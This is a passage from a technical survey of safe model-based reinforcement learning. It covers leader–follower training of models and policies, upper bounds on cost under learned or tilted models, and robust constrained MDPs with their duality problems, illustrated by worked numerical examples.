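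$$G_{\phi\theta}+G_{\phi\phi}\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-G_{\phi\phi}^{-1}G_{\phi\theta},$$

where the subscripts denote second derivatives and the Hessian $G_{\phi\phi}$ must be invertible. By the chain rule, the leader's total gradient is

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}-G_{\phi\theta}^{\top}\,G_{\phi\phi}^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\phi}.$$

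The second part is the implicit term. It measures how a change by the leader affects the leader's own objective through the follower's response.

Suppose the leader maximises $2\phi-\theta^2$ and the follower minimises $\tfrac12(\phi-\theta)^2$, so the follower always sets $\phi=\theta$. If the leader ignores this response, its gradient is $-2\theta$ and it stops at $\theta=0$. The follower then sets $\phi=0$, and the leader's value is 0. The implicit term adds 2 to the leader's gradient, because raising $\theta$ by one unit raises $\phi$ by one unit and $2\phi$ by two. The total gradient $2-2\theta$ is zero at $\theta=1$, where $\phi=1$ and the leader's value is 1.

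The pair $(0,0)$ is a Nash equilibrium, but $(1,1)$ is not, because if $\phi$ stayed at 1, the leader could return to $\theta=0$ and get a value of 2. Choosing $\theta=1$ is best only for a leader whose follower always responds. Moving first therefore doesn't change where training stops unless the leader's gradient includes the implicit term.

Rajeswaran and colleagues drop the implicit term in both of their programs, noting that similar approximations have worked well in other fields, and leave the full gradient for future work. Their programs differ from simultaneous training in the order and speed of the updates, but still search for the same equilibria. Murphy says the main advantage of the Stackelberg approach is provable convergence to a local optimum. This convergence depends on the implicit term. Without it, the leader in the example stops at a point where a small increase in $\theta$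 would still raise its value. Even with the term, the leader must learn more slowly than the follower, because its gradient assumes that the follower has already responded. When the players' objectives are not exactly opposite, Fiez and colleagues guarantee convergence only from a start near a stable equilibrium.

In the policy-led game, the implicit term measures how retraining the model on the new policy's data would change the predicted return. If the model can represent the real dynamics exactly and the policy tries every action, the best model is the same for every policy and the term is zero. Dropping the term matters more when the model is too small to fit the dynamics everywhere, but following it could then lead the policy to collect data that make the model predict too high a return.

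The term takes a lot of computation because it requires inverting a Hessian. The models of Rajeswaran and colleagues have two hidden layers of 512 units. There are 262,144 weights between those layers, and the Hessian for these weights alone has about 69 billion entries. The Hessian may also be nearly impossible to invert accurately. The algorithms in *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (2023) and *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) therefore add $\lambda$ times the identity matrix to the Hessian before inverting it. In the example, the leader then stops at $\theta=1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ the leader's value is 0.75, and with a very large $\lambda$ the implicit term disappears. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the term in a game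 where the policy leads and the model is adversarial.

### Training the model for the return of its policy

Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, keep an implicit term and change the leader's objective. In their method, optimal model design (OMD), the model leads, and it maximises the real return of the policy it induces instead of minimising prediction error. The follower is an action-value function $Q$ that must satisfy the Bellman equation of the model, which defines the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

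$$Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Bigl[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Bigr].$$

The model's parameters $\theta$ determine both its transitions and its rewards. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth substitute for the maximum over actions, which makes the equation differentiable. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. A change to the model therefore changes $Q$, then the policy, and finally the real return:

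$$\frac{dJ_r}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J_r}{\partial\pi}\cdot\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{dQ^*}{d\theta}.$$

Real data give the ordinary policy gradient, $\partial J_r/\partial\pi$, and the formula for the action probabilities gives $\partial\pi/\partial Q$. The last factor comes from differentiating the Bellman equation, as the previous derivation did with the follower's optimality condition. This calculation needs only the final $Q$, so the agent does not have to store the training steps that produced it.

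Computing each model update exactly would require training $Q$ to convergence in the current model and then solving a linear system with one unknown for every parameter of $Q$. The conjugate gradient method can solve this system through repeated matrix-vector products, without storing the matrix, but each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

The practical version of OMD avoids most of this. It updates $Q$ only once per model update, starting from the previous $Q$, and replaces the inverse matrix with the identity. It also replaces real return with the error of $Q$ in the real Bellman equation, because estimating return required more samples. The main computation this adds to the usual loop is a mixed second derivative, which automatic differentiation can apply without building a matrix.

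On cartpole, updating $Q$ 3 or 10 times instead of once made no significant difference, and neither did restoring the inverse Hessian. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the inverse helps only near an exact solution for $Q$, which the program never reaches, and that the Hessians of neural networks are often singular.

Replacing the inverse with the identity can make the leader stop at the wrong point. In the leader–follower example, multiplying the follower's objective by 4 leaves its response unchanged at $\phi=\theta$, but a leader that uses the identity overestimates the effect of that response by a factor of 4 and stops at $\theta=4$ with a value of −8. OMD is less vulnerable to this error because its model affects the real Bellman error only through $Q$. The shortcut changes the direction of each update, but the updates still stop if $Q$ has no real Bellman error left to reduce.

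OMD is most useful when the model is too small to predict everything. Nikishin and colleagues trained cartpole models with a single unit in each hidden layer, and one run reached the maximum return of 500 even though its model predicted unrealistic cart positions. They also prove that the error in the optimal action values is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the model's Bellman equation at the learned $Q$. The matching bound for likelihood training contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. But $\epsilon$ is measured in units of value and can grow with the horizon, so OMD may not remove a whole factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

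The freedom to mispredict is a serious drawback when there is a cost limit. Suppose a model predicts that every jump lands and earns 5, when in reality half the jumps land and earn 10. The average return is the same, so the model is ideal for choosing between jumping and walking round. But it predicts no falls, so it misses the real cost of jumping, which is 0.5. Such a simplification is plausible, since OMD learned deterministic transitions for a small problem whose real transitions were random. Nikishin and colleagues also found that the values of $Q$ tended to be too high, and needed a second value network to counter this. An agent trained this way would need a separate model of cost, fitted to recorded transitions and costs.

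### An equilibrium condition for cost

The equilibrium theorem has no term for cost. Suppose 15% of real jumps end in a fall, the model predicts exactly that, and the cost budget is 0.1. Jumping earns 8.5 and walking round earns 8. The policy's objective doesn't include cost, so the robot jumps. This is an equilibrium with the best possible return, but its expected cost of 0.15 is over the budget.

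For costs between 0 and 1 per step, an equilibrium condition that includes the budget would take the form

$$\ell(q,\pi)\le\epsilon_M\ \text{at every time step},\qquad J_c(\pi,q)\le d-m,$$

$$J_r(\pi,q)\ge J_r(\pi',q)-\epsilon_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi'\text{ with }J_c(\pi',q)\le d-m,$$

$$\text{where}\quad m=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_M}{2}}.$$

The margin $m$ comes from the earlier bound on average model error, applied to cost instead of reward. Real cost can exceed predicted cost by at most $m$, so the policy's real cost is at most $d$. This cost guarantee needs no coverage term because it concerns only the policy that collected the data. Coverage still affects return. If the model overstates the cost of the best safe policy, that policy's predicted cost may exceed the limit, and the agent will end up with a lower return.

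As with the simulation lemma, a small budget allows only a very small model error. This error is also hard to measure, because a low likelihood on fresh data may come from randomness in the environment rather than errors in the model.

The condition also applies only to a policy whose data the model has already fitted. During training, each new policy runs in reality before the model has seen any of its data, so its real cost may exceed the budget before the model can be corrected. The policy-led order limits this risk by keeping the new policy close to the last one. The model-led order lacks this limit, and the new policy may act differently in every state.

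## Turning a return bound into an upper bound on cost

The cost margin in the equilibrium condition relied on a model fitted to the policy's own transitions. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train a tilted model, and their theorem bounds only return. An agent that uses such a model under a cost budget also needs an upper bound on its real cost.

### How the tilt changes predicted cost

In the example with two equally likely outcomes with returns of 1 and 4, suppose one outcome also has a cost of 1. The real expected cost is 0.5 either way. The tilted model gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so its predicted cost is 0.2 if the low-return outcome has the cost and 0.8 if the high-return outcome does.

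A general formula follows from the definition of the tilted model, although it is a derivation and not a result in "Mismatched No More". Let $C(\tau)$ be the discounted cost of a trajectory. Since $q^*$ is proportional to $p^\pi R$,

$$J_c(\pi,q^*)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p^\pi}[R\,C]}{\mathbb{E}_{p^\pi}[R]}=J_c(\pi,p)+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,C)}{\mathbb{E}_{p^\pi}[R]}.$$

The covariance is positive if trajectories with higher costs tend to have higher returns, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. In the example, the covariance is −0.75 or +0.75 and the mean return is 2.5, so the predicted cost is off by 0.75/2.5 = 0.3 in one direction or the other. The formula describes the exact tilt, which a model can reach only if it has memory and all randomness comes from the transitions.

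The direction of the error therefore depends on the task. A fall that ends a run early also reduces its return, so the tilted model underestimates how often falls happen. Speeding saves time and raises return, so the model overestimates how often speeding happens. Adding 10 to both returns shrinks the error to 0.06, because the covariance stays the same while the mean return rises to 12.5.

Multiplying each modelled cost by the ratio $p/q$ would remove the error, since $0.2\times2.5$ and $0.8\times0.625$ both equal 0.5. But over a long trajectory this means multiplying many ratios together, which makes the estimate too variable to use.

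### Why the return bound fails for cost

Putting cost in place of return in the variational bound gives

$$\log J_c(\pi,p)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[\log C(\tau)+\log\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{q^\pi(\tau)}\Bigr].$$

This is a lower bound on cost, so it can make a harmful policy look acceptable. To keep the logarithm finite in the example, we add 0.1 to both costs and subtract it afterwards. Under the real dynamics, the bound is $\sqrt{1.1\times0.1}-0.1=0.23$. With a budget of 0.3, an agent relying on this bound would accept a policy whose real cost is 0.5.

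Training cannot turn this lower bound on cost into an upper bound. If the model and the policy are both trained to lower the bound, the model can lower it without limit by predicting transitions that almost never happen, because their correction terms are large and negative. If the model is trained to raise the bound instead, the bound approaches the real cost from below, so stopping early still leaves an underestimate.

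There are four ways to get an upper bound on cost. The first two are derived from the variational bounds described earlier, and the other two have published versions.

### Subtracting the cost from a ceiling

Choose a ceiling $B$ that is higher than the cost of any trajectory. Then $B-C(\tau)$ is always positive and can take the place of the return. A lower bound on its average gives an upper bound on cost:

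$$J_c(\pi,p)\;\le\;B-\exp\,\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[\log\bigl(B-C(\tau)\bigr)+\log\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{q^\pi(\tau)}\Bigr].$$

With a ceiling of 1.1, the harmful outcome counts as 0.1 and the harmless one as 1.1. The real dynamics give an upper bound of 0.77. The model tilted towards return gives 0.54 if the low-return outcome is harmful and 0.97 if the high-return outcome is. All three bounds are valid. The tilted model gives a tighter bound than the real dynamics when the low-return outcome is harmful, because the best model for this bound also makes harm less likely than it really is. That best model gives a bound of exactly 0.5, although it assigns the harmful outcome a probability of only 0.083, which is the cost estimate one would get by counting accidents in the model.

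When every step has a cost, MnM's theorem applies to the reward $b-c(s,a)$, where $b$ is larger than any single cost. The ceiling is then $b/(1-\gamma)$. MnM's classifier also works for this bound, since the ratio $p/q$ does not depend on reward or cost. As before, the guarantee requires that ratio to be exact.

A high ceiling magnifies model error. With $b=1.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the ceiling is 110, and an average total correction of −0.01 adds 1.1 to the bound. A policy that never causes harm would meet a budget of 0.2 only if its total correction were smaller than about 0.002 in size. But a ceiling barely above the largest cost also makes the bound loose, because the logarithm falls steeply as the ceiling minus the cost approaches zero. In the two-outcome example, raising the ceiling from 1.1 to 10 lowers the bound under the real dynamics from 0.77 to 0.51. Under the tilted model, it raises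 the bound to 1.9 or 2.4, even though no outcome can cost more than 1.

### Exponentiating the cost

VMBPO's objective can overstate return, which is a fault in a return bound but the right direction for cost. For a temperature $\eta>0$,

$$J_c(\pi,p)\;\le\;\max_q\,\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[C(\tau)+\frac1\eta\log\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{q^\pi(\tau)}\Bigr]\;\le\;\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{p^\pi}\bigl[e^{\eta C(\tau)}\bigr].$$

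The first inequality holds because the candidates for $q$ include the real dynamics, for which the middle expression equals the real cost. In the example with $\eta=1$, the maximum is 0.62, reached by a model that gives the harmful outcome a probability of 73%.

The bound is valid only after the expression has been fully maximised over models, and only if the class of models includes the real dynamics. Under the model tilted towards return, the same expression gives 0.01 if the low-return outcome is harmful, because the correction of −0.19 almost cancels the predicted cost of 0.2. The training is therefore adversarial, since the model has to raise the value of the expression while the policy lowers it.

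The temperature $\eta$ sets how much the bound penalises variation in cost. The bound is 0.51 at $\eta=0.1$, close to the mean, and 0.93 at $\eta=10$, close to the worst outcome. Preferring steady costs is reasonable when costs measure harm, unlike VMBPO's preference for variable returns.

### Adding a penalty for model error

CAP, short for conservative and adaptive penalty, raises the cost wherever the model may be wrong. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive its bound from the telescoping equation. For non-negative costs, it can be written as

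$$J_c(\pi,p)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\beta$ is the largest possible expected future cost and $u(s,a)$ is at least the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ at that state and action. The average is over states the policy visits in the model, so the agent can compute it without running the policy in reality. In the example, the tilted model is at a distance of 0.3 from the real dynamics. Leaving discounting aside, the bound is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 if the low-return outcome is harmful and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 if the high-return one is.

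In practice the distance is unknown. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues replace it with

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $n(s,a)$ counts the visits to each pair. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy that meets the budget with this penalty also meets it in reality.

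The penalty is very large at realistic sample sizes. One of Ma and colleagues' tests used a grid of 64 cells with four actions, a discount of 0.99 and a cost limit of 0.1, which appears to be an average per step, given the size of the reported returns. With $\delta=0.05$, even a policy with no predicted cost would need about 78 million visits to each state-action pair it uses to meet the limit, but the whole training run collected 15,000 samples. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty may leave no policy that meets the limit.

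They therefore use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ in the grid and adjust the weight $\kappa$ after each round by

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(\text{observed cost}-d)\bigr).$$

The weight rises when the real cost exceeds the budget and falls when the real cost is below it. This moves the real cost towards the budget whether or not the penalty covers the model's error, but the real cost may have to exceed the budget before the weight rises.

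Across 100 random grids, the adaptive version never broke the limit, while a version with no penalty broke it with about 10 of its 30 policies. Ma and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, but the theorem does not cover the adjusted penalty. In their appendix, they suggest that a surprisingly high return in the first round may have come from a policy that broke the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the reported count of zero violations.

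In a simulated running task, the limit on cost was 152 and training lasted 100 episodes:

| Penalty weight | Final return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

The adaptive weight produced a third more return than a fixed weight of 1, but led to a few violations. On a driving task whose limit was zero skids, the policy trained with the adaptive weight still broke the limit in 93 of 200 episodes. For the running task, the penalty was the largest spread that any model in an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, predicted for the next state. Because that spread also includes real randomness, it is only a rough substitute for model error.

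A robot trained in simulators faces the same problem. Designers often vary the simulator's physics at random and limit the average cost over the variations. If half the simulators predict no falls and half predict a 30% fall rate, the average of 15% meets a budget of 20%, even if the real rate is 30%. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A prediction that is wrong by a millimetre then adds little to the cost, although its total variation distance may be large. Since the distance to reality is unknown, *SPiDR* estimates it from the disagreement among simulators. The paper proves that this works if the mismatch is bounded and the penalty has a suitable weight. The weight is hard to choose, because simulators that all leave out the same hazard will give similar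 predictions.

### Taking the worst plausible model

The remaining option is to use the highest cost over an uncertainty set, which bounds real cost if the set contains the real dynamics. Suppose 50 of 100 recorded outcomes in the example were harmful. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm is then about 0.40 to 0.60, so the upper bound is about 0.60. This bound depends on the data, not on a tilted model.

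Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, use this bound for states the agent has rarely visited. Their planner assigns the maximum cost to every step in these states and assumes the worst plausible transitions. The agent explores only while an escape policy can still return it to familiar states within the budget. The guarantee must hold for all unfamiliar state-action pairs at once, so their chances of error add up. With 100 unfamiliar states and four actions, each of the 400 uncertainty sets can have at most a 0.01% chance of excluding the real dynamics if the total chance of such an error is to stay at 4%.

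*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) bounds the worst-case cost from above by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty, instead of searching for the worst model. Its method, SOOPER, therefore combines the two approaches. SOOPER also assumes a cautious fallback policy that meets the budget in every initially plausible model. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback policy takes over.

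Their theorem says that the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode, with high probability. But the check appears too weak when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 0.2, the fallback policy never falls, and each gamble has a 10% chance of a fall that costs 1. Until the robot falls, its cost so far is 0 and the estimate for the next gamble is 0.1, so the rule keeps allowing gambles. After three gambles the expected cost is 0.27, ignoring discounting. The theorem as stated does not exclude this case, so it seems to need a further condition. Counting 0.1 against the budget for every gamble, even when the robot doesn't fall, would limit the robot to one gamble, because the sum for a second would reach the budget.

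### Setting a margin below the budget

The four bounds assume exact averages over infinitely long runs. An agent that estimates these averages from a limited number of finite-length simulations needs a margin, so it plans to a limit $l$ below the budget $d$. Bossens and Bishop set $l\le d-2\epsilon$ for familiar states. One $\epsilon$ covers the difference between the model's cost and the real cost, and the other covers costs after the simulation stops.

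With a budget of 0.2 and $\epsilon=0.05$, the agent may plan for a cost of at most 0.1. At $\gamma=0.99$ and with rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the simulation must run for at least 760 steps. Halving $\epsilon$ raises the planning limit to 0.15, but the theory then requires at least 16 times as many visits, because that number depends on $1/\epsilon^4$.

If a penalty or an uncertainty set already covers model error, the margin needs to cover only sampling error and the costs left out of the simulation. For 10,000 independent simulated runs whose penalised costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sampling error at no more than 0.012 with 95% confidence. If the omitted costs add at most 0.01, a budget of 0.2 allows an estimated bound of up to about 0.178. The runs must not have been used to choose the policy, because the lowest of many cost estimates tends to be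 too low.

A margin can also offset errors over a whole training period. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) plans with a cost limit stricter than the real one. The margin offsets excess cost from errors in the model and from chance differences between expected and realised cost. The paper measures violation as the total over all steps, so staying under the limit later can make up for exceeding it earlier. This measure may suit limits on energy use or wear, but it is poorly suited to injuries.

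If the bound is loose or the margin large, every policy may fail the test, including safe ones. In the grid, CAP starts with a high penalty weight, such as 10, and halves it until some policy passes. This gives the agent a policy to run, but the weight then depends on the budget instead of on how wrong the model might be. For continuous tasks, CAP's planner keeps the action sequences with the lowest penalised costs when too few meet the limit, so it also acts without a guarantee. As and colleagues say that when no policy passes, the only remedies are a better simulator or safe learning in the real environment. A fallback policy like SOOPER's lets the agent act in the meantime, provided the fallback is safe.

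### What the bound says about a single episode

A valid bound limits only a policy's average cost over many runs, but this also limits how often a costly run can occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run costs $x$ or more is at most $d/x$. If a fall costs 1 and we ignore discounting, a budget of 0.01 ensures that at most 1% of runs include a fall.

Exponentiated cost can say more about rare, very costly runs, because

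$$\Pr\bigl(C(\tau)\ge x\bigr)\le e^{-\eta x}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^\pi}\bigl[e^{\eta C(\tau)}\bigr].$$

Suppose the number of falls per run follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.2. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 6.7% on the share of runs with three or more falls, while the exponential bound with the best choice of $\eta$ gives 0.5%. The actual share is about 0.1%.

A guarantee for the final policy also does not cover the policies that the agent ran during training. CAP's theory extends to them by dividing the total allowed chance of error among all the policies. In the grid with 30 policies, this raises the theoretical penalty by only 16%, so covering the training period would be practical if the original penalty were usable. The guarantee still bounds only each policy's expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget.

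Avoiding harm in every run requires a stricter formulation. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, set a list of unsafe states instead of a budget. They also treat a state as unsafe if disaster is unavoidable from it, such as a car that is too close to a pedestrian to brake. Their method, SMBPO, gives the agent a reward of $-P$ at every step forever once it enters a listed state. If disaster always follows within $H$ steps of becoming unavoidable, a sufficient penalty is

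$$P>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $P$ must exceed 0.11 when $H=10$ and 1.73 when $H=100$, because a later disaster is discounted more heavily. If $P$ exceeds this threshold, the best policy never chooses an unsafe action when a safe one is available.

To allow for model error, Thomas and colleagues value each action using the worst next state in a set that must contain the real one. If some action's worst-case value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. This guarantee covers every run from such a state, but it assumes deterministic dynamics. They also sketch a stochastic version, in which an action is unsafe if disaster eventually follows with probability at least $p$, and they assume that disaster then follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. This version does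 not give a usable penalty because its formula requires $q\gamma^H > p$, and they note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$.

The program they tested also averages over an ensemble of models instead of taking the worst case, which they found too cautious for exploration. On four simulated robots, SMBPO matched or beat the returns of methods without a model, with a fraction of the safety violations. Some violations still occurred. These results support planning ahead with a penalty, but they do not test the worst-case guarantee.

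CAP and SMBPO fit their models to recorded transitions, SOOPER and E4 also learn theirs from data, and SPiDR starts with simulators that its users supply. In all five, the pessimistic estimate guides the policy but does not train the model. No published method appears to train a model and a policy jointly on an upper bound on cost. The bound that subtracts cost from a ceiling would be a natural starting point, because it holds for every model and can be tightened by changing either the model or the policy. But the model that makes this bound tightest is tilted away from harm, while the model that makes the return bound tightest is tilted towards reward. When harmful behaviour earns high reward, the two bounds may require opposite changes to the model.

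## Understating return and overstating cost with learned models

The two bounds can also require opposite models when the model is deliberately pessimistic. Suppose a policy takes a gamble where one outcome has a return of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has a return and cost of 0. The costly outcome's real probability is 0.5, but the data determine it only to within 0.1, so the uncertainty set contains every model that gives this outcome a probability $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. A lower bound on return requires $q=0.4$, and an upper bound on cost requires $q=0.6$.

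An agent with only one adversarial model often trains it to lower a weighted sum, return minus $\lambda$ times cost. The weight $\lambda$, called a multiplier, is the amount of return that offsets one unit of cost. In the gamble the sum is $(1-\lambda)q$, so training moves the model to $q = 0.4$ whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The predicted cost is then 0.4, which is within a budget of 0.45, but the real cost is 0.5, which exceeds it.

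The adversary's minimum is still a valid lower bound on the real weighted sum. At $\lambda=0.5$ the minimum is 0.2 and the real sum is 0.25. The minimum gives little information about cost alone, because a high return can offset a high cost. If the minimum is $m$ and no return exceeds $R_{\max}$, the real cost is at most $(R_{\max}-m)/\lambda$. This limit is 1.6 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.64 at $\lambda=10$. A single model can therefore give a useful limit on cost if $\lambda$ is large, but it then predicts a return of 0.6, which is too high.

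### Robust constrained decision processes

The problem that calls for both bounds is the robust constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(\pi)\le d,$$

$$L(\pi)=\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}J_r(\pi,q),\qquad U(\pi)=\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}J_c(\pi,q).$$

Both searches are over the same uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$, but they may find different models. The set usually allows each estimated probability to vary within a range that shrinks as data accumulate. Both bounds hold if the set contains the real dynamics.

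Each search is tractable if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst transition for one state and action can be chosen independently of all the others. The worst-case cost from each state then satisfies

$$U(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{q\in\mathcal Q_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,U(s')\Bigr],$$

and the worst-case return satisfies the same equation with rewards and a minimum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes rectangularity as, in a precise sense, the minimal assumption under which step-by-step calculations of this kind find the best policy. The drawback is extra caution. A single unknown, such as the friction of a floor, may cause all of a model's errors, but a rectangular set lets every cell of the floor be as slippery as possible in one place and as sticky as possible in another.

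Researchers have disagreed about which worst case to use. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, define the problem with separate worst cases for return and cost, but then evaluate both in one common model. They argue that a single real trajectory produces both, so the designer can choose the worst model for whichever matters more. Although there is only one real environment, the agent doesn't know which model describes it, and the bounds on return and cost can both be valid even if they come from different models. Their evaluation, on a stock-ordering task, compares returns but not constraint costs, so it would not show whether the common model understates cost.

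Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, search separately for the worst-case return and the worst-case cost in a method called R3C. A variant, RC, uses the worst case only for cost and takes return from the ordinary model. They recommend RC where a change in the dynamics affects cost much more than return. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also use separate worst cases. They require a minimum amount of some utility instead of limiting a cost, so both searches are minimisations, but the two can still end at different models.

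Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, objects that a model chosen for return alone, or for cost alone, ignores half of the problem. He searches for the model with the worst weighted sum. For the gamble, where real return and real cost are both 0.5, the choices give these predictions:

| Worst case for | Predicted return | Predicted cost | Budget of 0.45 |
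|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | 0.4 | 0.4 | Appears met |
| Cost only | 0.6 | 0.6 | Exceeded |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda<1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | Appears met |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda>1$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | Exceeded |
| Return and cost separately | 0.4 | 0.6 | Exceeded |

Only the separate searches bound both quantities in the right direction.

### Adjusting the multiplier does not correct the error

Training usually raises $\lambda$ when the predicted cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. The adversary would switch to the right model if $\lambda$ rose above 1, but in the gamble this rule lowers $\lambda$.

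Suppose the policy gambles with probability $x$ and otherwise takes a safe option with a return of 0.2 and no cost. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, gambling scores best, the adversary picks 0.4, and the predicted cost of 0.4 is under budget. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the safe option scores best and the predicted cost is 0. The multiplier therefore falls in both cases. Training ends with $\lambda=0$, a policy that always gambles, and a real cost of 0.5.

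With separate searches, $L=0.2+0.2x$ and $U=0.6x$. The limit $U\le0.45$ gives $x=0.75$, with a guaranteed return of 0.35. The real return is 0.425 and the real cost is 0.375. The multiplier $\lambda$ that supports this solution is 1/3, because increasing $x$ raises $U$ three times as much as $L$. Even at this multiplier, a single adversary would pick 0.4, so better tuning of $\lambda$ would not help.

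### When duality fails

Separate bounds correct the predictions, but the agent still has to find a good policy. The usual way is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\bigl[L(\pi)-\lambda\,(U(\pi)-d)\bigr].$$

The original problem fixes the policy before choosing the multiplier $\lambda$, so the penalty for any violation can grow without limit. The Lagrangian method reverses this order because finding a policy for a fixed $\lambda$ is an unconstrained problem. The two orders give the same value only if strong duality holds.

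In a single known model, strong duality holds if some policy's cost is strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The proof relies on return and cost both being linear in a policy's visits to states and actions, and on the set of achievable visits being convex (any average of two members is also a member). In the robust problem, each policy's visits come from its own worst model. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the resulting set is not convex, so the usual proof fails, though duality might still hold. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a concrete problem in which duality does fail, because the two orders give different values. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) states that Slater's condition is also insufficient when costs are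 averaged over time.

Suppose, for example, that only two stationary policies are worth considering. The bold one has $L=8$ and $U=0.4$, and the cautious one has $L=4$ and $U=0$. With a budget of 0.2, only the cautious policy is allowed, so the best guaranteed return is 4. The Lagrangian value is 6, reached at $\lambda=10$, where both policies score the same. An agent that trains at this multiplier can end up with the bold policy, whose worst-case cost is twice the budget.

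Choosing one of the two policies at random before each run and following it throughout would close this gap. If both are equally likely to be chosen, the worst-case return is at least 6 and the worst-case cost is at most 0.2. In general, the model that is worst for one policy may not be worst for the other, so the mixture's guarantees are at least as good as the average of the two policies' guarantees. With a single model, some stationary policy always visits each state and action as often as the mixture does, but in the robust problem there may be no stationary policy that does so in every model. The agent would then have to store more than one policy, and half of the runs would still follow one whose expected cost may exceed the budget.

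### Conflicting gradients and the epigraph method

Even when strong duality holds, the agent must still find the best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$. With a single model, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$, and the policy gradient leads to the best policy if runs can start in every state. With two worst models, one for return and one for cost, the gradient is the sum of terms from two different environments, and these terms can cancel.

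Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, prove this with an uncertainty set of two models and a choice between two actions. Their objective is a cost to minimise, separate from the cost in the constraint. Whether a policy always takes the first action or always takes the second, the first model is worst for the objective and the second model is worst for the constraint.

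Shifting the second policy slightly towards the first action improves the objective in the first model but raises the constraint cost in the second. With equal weights, the two effects cancel in every state, so training stops, even though changing the action in every state would lower the weighted sum. A small change to the example makes the second policy a strict local optimum, which attracts nearby policies. For any discount $\gamma$, there is a case with costs of at most 1 per step where the shortfall is at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, or about 1.7 at $\gamma=0.9$.

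Their remedy is the epigraph form, which turns the return into a second requirement. For a threshold $y$, the largest violation is

$$\Delta_y(\pi)=\max\bigl\{\,y-L(\pi),\;U(\pi)-d\,\bigr\}.$$

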